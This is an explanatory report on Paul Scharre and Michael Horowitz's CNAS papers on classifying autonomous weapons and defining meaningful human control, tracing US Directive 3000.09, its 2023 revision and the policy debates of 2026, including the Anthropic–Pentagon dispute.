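# Paul Scharre and CNAS on autonomous weapons and human approval of targets

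## The authors, the law and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets that no person has individually chosen. Navies have used simple autonomous weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Whether armed forces should go further, and how much a human must still decide, became an international question in 2012 and 2013. Two Americans, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, have worked on this question inside and outside government. In 2015 they wrote a series of papers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy think tank. The papers sorted weapons by whether a human decides which specific targets to strike, and proposed three components of "meaningful human control". In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argued that the law of war requires a human to approve each attack, but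 not each target within it.

Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and then worked at the Pentagon as a civilian policy official. By 2015 he was a fellow at CNAS, where he is now executive vice president. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was an adjunct fellow there at the time. He later worked at the Pentagon under President Biden, first as director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and then as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, and has since returned to the university. In their Pentagon jobs, both men were in charge of the US rules on autonomous weapons, about ten years apart.

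Their papers came out of CNAS's Ethical Autonomy project, which ran from 2014 to 2016 with funding from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. The first paper, published in February 2015, set out the classification. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) discussed the standard of control in March. A month later, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) summarized both in four pages for diplomats.

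### How a strike works, and the rules it must meet

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. Someone first has to find it, perhaps with an aircraft that picks up its signal. Someone then has to identify it as a military radar and not the one that serves the local airport. Sensors track it in case it moves. A person or a machine selects it, which means deciding that this radar is the one to hit. The crew fires, and the missile's seeker guides the missile to the radar. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain".

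Machines have long done much of this work. A homing munition, a guided weapon launched at a known target, steers itself to that target. Software can also find, identify and track targets. People disagree about whether machines should select targets, because that choice determines who or what gets hit.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict bear on that choice. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target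 turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains all three rules. The United States never ratified it, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes the same rules in some form.

This law does not mention autonomous weapons. Scharre and colleagues told the diplomats that no specific provision prohibits them, so some uses might be illegal and others lawful. On that view, a weapon that homes on any radar it detects might be lawful to use over open sea but unlawful next to a civilian airport.

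### The campaign for a ban

On 19 November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The following April it and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Campaigners doubted that a machine could make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require, and asked who would answer for its mistakes. Many also held that letting a machine decide to kill a person is an affront to human dignity. In 2013 Article 36, a British group named after the protocol's rule on legal review of new weapons, reframed the demand in positive terms, saying that states should keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group left open what would make control meaningful, a question the CNAS primer of March 2015 tried to answer.

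Governments took the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its member states agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in May 2014 and April 2015, and in 2016 the members set up a formal group of governmental experts. The UN's New Agenda for Peace later set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026. That goal was still unmet in July 2026, largely because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

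In their short primer for the April 2015 meeting, the CNAS authors neither backed a ban nor dismissed the campaign. Scharre and colleagues accepted that autonomous weapons might prove more precise than soldiers and would not commit atrocities out of rage. They also pointed out that soldiers have often held their fire when the law allowed them to shoot, and that a machine might not. People might find it easier to kill if they could pass the moral burden to a machine. The authors were firmer on dignity, writing that the law protects civilians and fighters who are out of action but gives combatants no right to a dignified death. That rules out dignity as a legal claim, but the campaigners' objection was largely moral and did not need a basis in treaty law.

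The authors wanted delegates to spend more time on a different danger, that autonomous systems on opposing sides might react to each other in unintended ways and escalate a crisis. They compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs interacted and the US stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value in a very short time. Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers, and the authors suggested that states consider using humans as circuit breakers for autonomous systems.

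### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, the US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive. His line-by-line annotation of the revised text, Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*, is the best public guide to what the directive does.

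Its definitions classify weapons by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, and it remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to strike. A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can step in and halt before the damage becomes unacceptable.

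All of these must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has deliberately never defined "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the UN that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A flexible standard is reasonable as engineering advice, since a gun that defends a ship at sea and a robot in a city street need different safeguards. But it is hard to enforce as a rule, because an outsider cannot show that a given weapon falls short.

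The policy's main enforceable requirement is a review by senior officials, who must approve certain autonomous weapons before a military service begins formal development and again before it fields them. In the original version, these officials were two under secretaries and the leadership of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. The aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or things its operators did not mean to target. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are some autonomous ones, chiefly supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets, along with non-lethal devices for use against equipment. The deputy secretary can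 also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Directive's definitions separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, while its review separates autonomous weapons that need special permission from those that do not. Neither distinction creates a category of banned weapons.

### The 2023 revision

Pentagon rules require officials to revisit a directive every ten years, and Horowitz's office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. When the new version came out on 25 January 2023, Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre broadly agreed. The drafters kept the core definitions, the two-stage review, the waiver and the phrase about human judgment. Scharre wrote that dropping that phrase would have been "very significant".

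Some of the smaller edits loosened the rules. The 2012 text required the department to "ensure" that weapons work as expected; the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre called softer. The old exemption for defensive systems applied only where people were present and could physically shut the weapon down. The new text allows the people and the weapon to be in different places on a network, and it allows supervised weapons to defend uncrewed vehicles and ships without senior approval. A single senior official can now request the waiver, whereas the old wording named all three.

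Other edits tightened the rules. Weapons must now complete their engagements within a set area as well as a set time. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for further input. Scharre took this to mean that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Acquisition officials must also record why a weapon does not need review, so that no weapon misses a review because nobody checked whether it needed one.

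Scharre thought the most important edit was the definition of "specific target group". An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select such a group, but until 2023 no one had said how broad it could be. The new text gives a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla as examples, and rules out a general class such as one model of tank. Without that limit, a commander could "select" every enemy tank in a province and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Some cases are still hard to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Directive does not settle whether a human has still selected the targets if the swarm then searches for individual tanks that it identifies as having belonged to the formation. A search for whatever tanks are in the area,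 however, looks much more like pursuit of a target class than of a specific group.

### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the Directive does not require a "human in the loop", though officials often say it does, and that his office left the phrase out on purpose. He also writes that the Directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but that decision can come well before the weapon finds its target.

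His examples show how long before an attack the human judgment can be made. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under direct human control, but an operator can switch it to automatic when too many missiles come in at once. Next he imagines a missile for use where radio links fail. A commander authorises force and a pilot launches the missile, which then looks for a target with computer vision, and no one can overrule it. His last example is an uncrewed aircraft with orders to shoot down enemy bombers. The human judgment in that case is a commander's decision to send it on the mission, which approves a class of targets and leaves the aircraft to pick the specific ones.

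In June 2026 a Defense Department official contradicted Horowitz, telling reporters that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Directive's text supports Horowitz. It defines a class of weapons that, once activated, need no further action from an operator, and it sets out a procedure for approving them, which would be pointless if the policy ruled them out. The official's statement can be true only if "in the loop" means that somebody authorised the use of force at some stage, a definition that would also cover firing an artillery shell. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

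The Directive less clearly allows a weapon nobody can stop. It defines supervised weapons separately, which implies that other autonomous weapons may lack an off switch. Yet it also ties AI-enabled weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the human-judgment standard to mean that operators must be able to intervene and override, a requirement Horowitz's missile would not meet. The senior reviews would presumably show which reading the Pentagon applies, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

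### Changes under way in 2026

The Directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command, but gives no instruction about a human in the loop. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter that a hurried rewrite with weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline fell in early September.

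Analysts have also questioned whether the Directive covers the right systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal has merit because a person can approve every target and still do little more than accept a machine's list.

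Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the senior review and the phrase about appropriate human judgment into statute, create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with a law on the human's central place in decisions about force. The bill was still unsettled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to include such limits.

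One provision, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would require weapons to allow for human supervision and include some means of intervention or termination. The Directive does not clearly require this. Read literally, the provision would rule out fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that no human can monitor and halt, along with Horowitz's missile. It would still not require a human to choose each target.

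## How the CNAS papers classify weapons by the human's role

Diplomats began discussing a ban on autonomous weapons before they had agreed what the term covered. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) tried to settle the vocabulary. They looked at how armed forces already used automation, and tried to separate the guided weapons of the previous seventy years from the future weapons that worried campaigners. Their test is whether a human has decided on the specific targets the weapon will strike.

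### Three meanings of autonomy

In its simplest sense, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Scharre and Horowitz identified three different things people mean by the word and called them dimensions.

One dimension of autonomy is the machine's relationship to the person in charge of it. A semi-autonomous machine works for a while, then stops and waits for a person, who is "in the loop". A supervised machine keeps going while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. With a fully autonomous machine, nobody can step in, and the human is "out of the loop". Another dimension is the machine's complexity. People tend to call a toaster automatic and a programmable thermostat automated, and some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, such as a robot that taught itself to walk. The third is the task the machine performs. A self-driving car steers itself,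 but its passenger still chooses the destination.

The dimensions vary independently. A landmine and a toaster both work by simple switches with no human in the loop, and the landmine is deadly only because of its task. A missile can have a better seeker, or the ability to avoid threats on its way, while a human still chooses its target.

Definitions of autonomous weapons based on complexity can cover no weapons at all. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, pointed out that such machines were unlikely any time soon, so Britain's stated policy against autonomous weapons had little practical effect. In 2014 Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, gave another reason to avoid such definitions.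 Once a machine can play chess, people tend to decide that chess never needed real intelligence, so a definition that requires intelligence may never apply to any weapon.

### The three definitions

Scharre and Horowitz therefore built their definitions around a single task, the selection of specific targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon automates one or more targeting functions, but its purpose is to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on.
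- An autonomous weapon has the purpose, once someone activates it, of selecting and engaging targets that no human has specifically decided on.
- A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that human operators can monitor and, if necessary, halt.

This list has no specific definition of fully autonomous weapons, which are those that nobody can monitor and halt. They fall under the general definition of an autonomous weapon, though the paper discusses them separately.

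The CNAS wording is close to that of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, with some important changes. The 2012 Directive called a weapon autonomous if it could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A reader could take that phrase to cover homing missiles, which also need no further intervention after launch. The CNAS definition excludes them because it depends on whether a human had already decided on the target. The authors also used the word "decision" only for what people do, to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

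They made another change without explaining it. The Directive covers any weapon that "can" select its own targets, while the CNAS definition covers a weapon that "is intended to" do so. A ship's defences with an automatic mode that the crew never plan to use would be autonomous under the Directive, but arguably not under the CNAS wording. Crootof preferred the Directive's approach, and her own definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of". Her approach is better for a treaty, since inspectors can examine what a weapon does but not what its owners intend.

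The CNAS definition of supervision is also looser than the Directive's, because it requires only that operators can halt the weapon, not that they can do so before the damage becomes unacceptable.

### The test applied to real weapons

Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War was one of the first homing munitions. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones that steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at an enemy ship they had already found, so Scharre and Horowitz classed the Wren as semi-autonomous.

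An air-to-air missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. At long range the pilot can't see the enemy aircraft and relies on radar data, the aircraft's height and speed, and electronic signals that help tell friend from foe. The missile is launched without data on that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The paper still classifies it as semi-autonomous, because the pilot has chosen the target and uses tactics and procedures to ensure that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it turns on. In the *New York Times*, Eric Lipton (2023) quotes Scharre comparing such missiles to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. If the pilot misjudges, though, the missile may be unable to detect that it has found the wrong aircraft.

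The sensor fuzed weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, spreads submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition carries an infrared sensor and attacks a hot vehicle beneath it. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot has chosen the group, even without knowing which submunition will hit which tank. Scharre acknowledged in 2014 that if a pilot dropped the bomb with no particular vehicles in mind, it "would be selecting its own targets". In the 2015 paper, he and Horowitz added that such a drop would be pointless because the submunitions cannot search a wide area.

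Aegis, a defence system on US Navy ships, and Patriot, its counterpart on land, can operate with a human approving each shot. In their wartime modes, they fire at any incoming threat that meets preset criteria. Operators then don't choose the individual missile or aircraft to target, but they can watch the system and shut it down, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz listed at least 30 countries that had such weapons in service or development, including systems that protect tanks from rockets. These weapons defended bases and crewed vehicles, and fired at objects rather than people. The one possible exception was a South Korean sentry robot, and sources disagreed about whether it could shoot without a person's approval.

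The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that destroys radars. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect to find radars, and it flies a search pattern until it detects one that meets its criteria, then dives into it. The crew chooses the target class but does not know which radar the Harpy will hit. The CNAS papers classify it as a fully autonomous weapon, with the human out of the loop.

They also put encapsulated torpedo mines, a kind of sea mine, there. When a ship passes, the mine releases a torpedo that chases a target no human picked. Russia and China had such a mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015. People usually leave ordinary mines out of this debate because those mines are simple and explode where somebody placed them.

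Scharre and Horowitz thought a weapon's risk depends on its category and also on whether it can move, how large an area it covers, how many civilians are nearby, whether it attacks people or objects, and how much it can destroy. The category alone does not determine whether anyone should use the weapon. An autonomous gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could easily be less dangerous to civilians than a semi-autonomous bomb over a city.

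### Why search time matters more than the sensor

The United States also has a weapon that homes on radars, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM. Its seeker may work in much the same way as the Harpy's, yet the authors class the HARM as a homing munition and therefore as semi-autonomous. Dividing each weapon's maximum range by its top speed shows why:

- Harpy: 500 km ÷ 185 km/h = about 2.7 hours
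- HARM: 90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h = 0.075 hours, or about 4.5 minutes

The Harpy can stay in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM, and longer if it flies below top speed. The HARM has no time to search a wide area, so a crew that fired one without first picking a particular radar would probably waste it. A Harpy crew can launch with only a rough idea of where the radars are and let the weapon search for them.

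Weapons that search for targets have not always been useful. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could look for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. It left service in the 1990s, and Scharre reports that naval officers told him nobody had worked out how to use it. Ships often did not know where to send it. If they had known where the Soviet ships were, they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

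A long flight does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A cruise missile can fly for hours to a place a human chose, and Israel's Harop, a later version of the Harpy, keeps a person in the loop to choose targets. Search time and area matter because they determine whether the crew must know the target before launch. The papers give no figure at which a homing munition becomes a loitering one, and engineers could build a weapon that searches for ten minutes or forty.

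### What a supervisor can and cannot do

Armed forces use supervised weapons when missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, which also makes it hard to veto one. Scharre wrote that operators may not realise a system is malfunctioning until it has engaged something it should not have. They can then shut it down to prevent further mistakes. Such mistakes happened in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents.

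In 2015 operators were on the same base or vehicle as the weapon, so they could disable it by hand if its software failed or was hacked. But in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz quote in an appendix, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, wrote that when machines decide in nanoseconds, their supervisors may in practice be out of the loop. That is a fair concern about the first shot, but in an attack that lasts several minutes, a crew that notices the first mistake can still prevent the next.

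Crootof pointed out that the CNAS definition of a human-supervised weapon does not require anyone to supervise it, so a weapon could keep the label while its crew was elsewhere. She also doubted that a human in the loop always adds much. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, counts as semi-autonomous because an operator must approve each launch. But the operator has only seconds to decide, and people tend to trust a computer's judgement over their own. An operator who approves every recommendation may contribute no more than a supervisor who never uses the veto. The CNAS classification depends on whether a human decides, regardless of how carefully.

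### Do homing weapons already select targets?

The strongest challenge to the classification came from Mark Gubrud, a member of the campaign group International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who argued that many homing weapons already select targets, whatever their crews intended. Scharre and Horowitz replied in a footnote that, if he was right, autonomous weapons had existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole discussion was "a lot of fuss for nothing". They saw a significant difference between a weapon that pursues a target a person has chosen and one that searches a wide area for targets itself.

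Gubrud (2015) answered that the concern was about the future. His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon then entering production. A promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile avoiding unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship to attack, with no human in contact. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud wrote that if a human only has to name the target, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. He explained that such a missile must compare what its sensors detect with stored data and strike when the match is good enough, because it would never strike if its designers demanded complete certainty.

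Crootof agreed in part. She thought missiles that lock on after launch blur the line, since autonomous weapons also work within limits humans set. But she found Gubrud's alternative too broad. He would call any system autonomous while it operates without further human intervention, which groups together weapons with very different amounts of human involvement. She credited the CNAS definitions with making clear how specific the human's choice has to be. Her example was a robot vacuum cleaner, which can either clean a dirty spot its owner picks or be let loose on the room to find the dirt itself.

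Both sides are right about part of the process. With a homing missile, a person decides which ship to sink, and the missile then has to recognise that ship. The CNAS definition covers only the decision. Leaving out recognition matters a great deal when a missile travels a long way and has to find one ship among several, some of them perhaps civilian, though it hardly matters when a torpedo runs a short distance towards a ship the crew has just located. A missile that hits the wrong ship still counts as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended the mistake.

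The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also open to argument. Gubrud asked whether an operator could specify a group by type, location, allegiance or behaviour, and the CNAS paper gives examples but no rule. A pilot who sees six tanks in a field and drops a sensor fuzed weapon on them has clearly chosen a specific group. If a seventh vehicle drives in as the bomb falls, the bomb may hit it too, although nobody chose it as a target.

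A commander might know that ten radars are hidden somewhere in a province and send Harpies to destroy those ten. The commander does not know where any of them is, and a Harpy would attack an eleventh radar just as readily. On the authors' account of the Harpy, this is still an autonomous attack on a target class. A weapon that could recognise each of the ten by a unique signature and ignore all others would be semi-autonomous, even if it searched for hours. The authors thought this capability might become possible. On this reading, a group is specific when someone can say before launch which objects belong to it and the weapon can be expected to attack only those.

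Lawyers are still working out what selecting a target involves, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no accepted account of it. If an operator chooses "enemy vehicles" and a machine then finds one, both have done some of the selecting. Sari proposes that definitions focus on how people and machines divide the work, which would make it harder to hide a large machine role behind a small human one.

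### A line or a spectrum?

Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 statement that autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, "generally do not exist today" is no longer true. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that around 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. According to the drones' maker, people selected the area and AI identified the targets. By the CNAS test these were autonomous weapons, and unlike the Harpy they killed people whom no human had individually chosen.

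Other Ukrainian drones are harder to classify. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes weapons that can finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last kilometre. A drone that continues towards the tank its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. If it can instead switch to anything in its library of permitted targets, it becomes autonomous when the link fails.

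Horowitz now puts less weight on the dividing line. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They say the degree of autonomy reflects how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and depends on human choices about its use as well as on technology.

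The two approaches can coexist, as Crootof suggested in 2015 when she treated autonomy as both a yes-or-no property and a matter of degree. A spectrum helps engineers judge how much testing a weapon needs, but rules also need a threshold, because a weapon either goes to senior officials for review or does not. Governments have not yet agreed on a threshold. The UN expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but Horowitz and Kahn note that the report characterises these weapons without yet defining them. The chair's June draft, which Sari quotes, described systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. That wording is closer to the Directive's focus on capability than to the CNAS focus on a human decision.

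A dispute in early 2026 showed the consequences of using loose terms. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "fully autonomous weapons" or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says the deal barred the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

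The two companies' limits sound alike but may cover different weapons. Under the CNAS paper's definitions, a ban on only fully autonomous weapons would still permit supervised weapons that pick their own targets. The Directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes supervised weapons, so OpenAI's limit would cover them if the contract follows that definition. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because "nobody knows what they mean", but not to Anthropic's position. He and Kahn attribute the dispute partly to the difference between that phrase and the Pentagon's term. They also doubt that large language models would add much to such weapons yet, since the weapons usually need narrow software that can run on board.

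## What makes human control meaningful in the 2015 primer

In their March 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre shifted their focus from whether a human decides on the targets to how good that decision is. They feared that without an agreed definition, "meaningful human control" would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and diplomats would base bad policy on it.

### Two readings and three concerns

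Some people who used the phrase "meaningful human control" saw it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that armed forces can obey the existing law of war. Others wanted a new legal principle, equal in rank to distinction and proportionality, that would make a weapon without such control illegal even if its user could meet every existing rule. A few, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, thought the law already contained this principle. They argued that nobody had needed to spell it out because using force had always required direct human control.

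Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between these readings. They asked what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could comply with all existing rules, and found three answers in the campaigners' writings.

One concern in the primer was accountability. If a weapon that normally works lawfully malfunctions and hits the wrong target, perhaps nobody answers for the deaths, because none of the people who built, tested and launched it chose that target. Another concern was moral responsibility. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement, and some argue that humans should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The last was controllability. Militaries rarely want weapons they cannot control, but one that fears falling behind a rival may accept the risk. A faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets.

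### Starting from weapons already in use

To find a standard that met these concerns, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. They argued that states would never adopt a definition that outlawed such weapons, some of which reduce civilian casualties. They also pointed out that the campaign was about future weapons, so a definition that condemned much of the existing arsenal would miss whatever was new about autonomy.

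The primer borrows from Asaro an example of human control that is not meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target. The campaign group Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

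A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can look rather like the person who presses a button when a bulb lights up. The pilot relies on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still counted this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether to shoot. But an observer might struggle to tell this pilot from one who always fires when the display shows an enemy, and who is doing much the same job as the person with the button.

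When a squad enters a building to kill enemy fighters, several people share control. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has ordered the raid, and a soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. None of them has all the information. The primer concludes that people may rely on others' decisions, provided they do not trust them blindly, and that each person is accountable for his or her own part.

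Horowitz and Scharre accepted that supervised ship defences are also under their crews' control, even though nobody approves each shot, because such systems had been in use for decades without serious doubts about their legality.

### Why the authors rejected "full" awareness and a compulsory abort

Campaigners had already proposed two sets of requirements. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, the group Article 36 said that operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a computer or colleague has suggested a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. It also said that a human must take a positive action to start the attack, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The group added that setting a weapon's mission parameters was not enough, because someone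 would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the campaign group to which Gubrud belonged, went further at the UN in May 2014. It said commanders need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place they are attacking and must be able to respond to any changes there since they planned the attack. It said they must also take an active part, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

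Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Scharre had written in 2014 that a strict reading of ICRAC's conditions would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He and Horowitz preferred Article 36's word "adequate".

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sided with them and added a humanitarian argument. A commander may have to choose between a precision-guided missile and a piloted bomber. The bomber puts a human closer to the target, but the missile may need less explosive force and kill fewer civilians. She also thought requiring time for deliberation could endanger troops whose defences must react before anyone has noticed an incoming missile.

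Armies have long used weapons that they couldn't recall after launch, such as catapults. This history is a good reason not to require an abort button on every weapon, but a weaker one for weapons that search for targets for hours, such as the Harpy. A catapult's rock lands before much can change, whereas civilians could move into the area while a Harpy is searching it. Someone who accepts catapults could still insist on a way to recall any weapon that flies longer than a set time.

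### The three components

The authors arrived at three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

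The requirement of an informed, conscious decision excludes the person watching the light bulb and anyone who fires a weapon without realising it. The information requirement excludes deliberate but uninformed attacks, such as launching a radar-hunting weapon without checking whether an airport's radar is in the search area. The requirement for design, testing and training excludes a weapon whose behaviour even a careful crew cannot predict. This last requirement draws on Directive 3000.09, which calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, displays that operators can understand, time limits and protection against hacking.

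The three components do not rule out a missile that cannot be recalled, because a trained crew can control it by knowing how it behaves, where it fails and when not to fire it. They also do not rule out autonomous weapons as a class. A commander who has a predictable weapon and knows that a stretch of sea contains no civilian ships might satisfy all three without choosing a specific ship to attack. The primer leaves open whether control should apply to each attack or at some other level.

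Article 36 listed accountability as a separate requirement, whereas Horowitz and Scharre expected it to follow from informed decisions. Crootof showed why it might not. A trained operator could make an informed decision to use a well-tested autonomous weapon whose actions then amount to a serious violation of the law of war. International criminal law generally punishes only wilful acts, so nobody would be guilty. Knowing who launched the weapon would not change that, and she proposed making states pay for the harm instead. Horowitz and Scharre themselves wrote that accountability needed more research.

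In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), CNAS offered the primer's components of meaningful human control as a description of control "in weapons today". It took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it. CNAS also told delegates that the components showed how people control weapons "that are not autonomous". That does not quite match the primer, whose examples included supervised autonomous defences.

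### How Patriot crews lost control

An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how people can lose control of a weapon while operating it. On 24 March the computer of a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes on radars. Equipment that identifies friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it performed badly, as it had in many exercises. The battery was in its semi-autonomous mode, so a human had to approve the shot. The operator accepted the computer's identification, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's crew. Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

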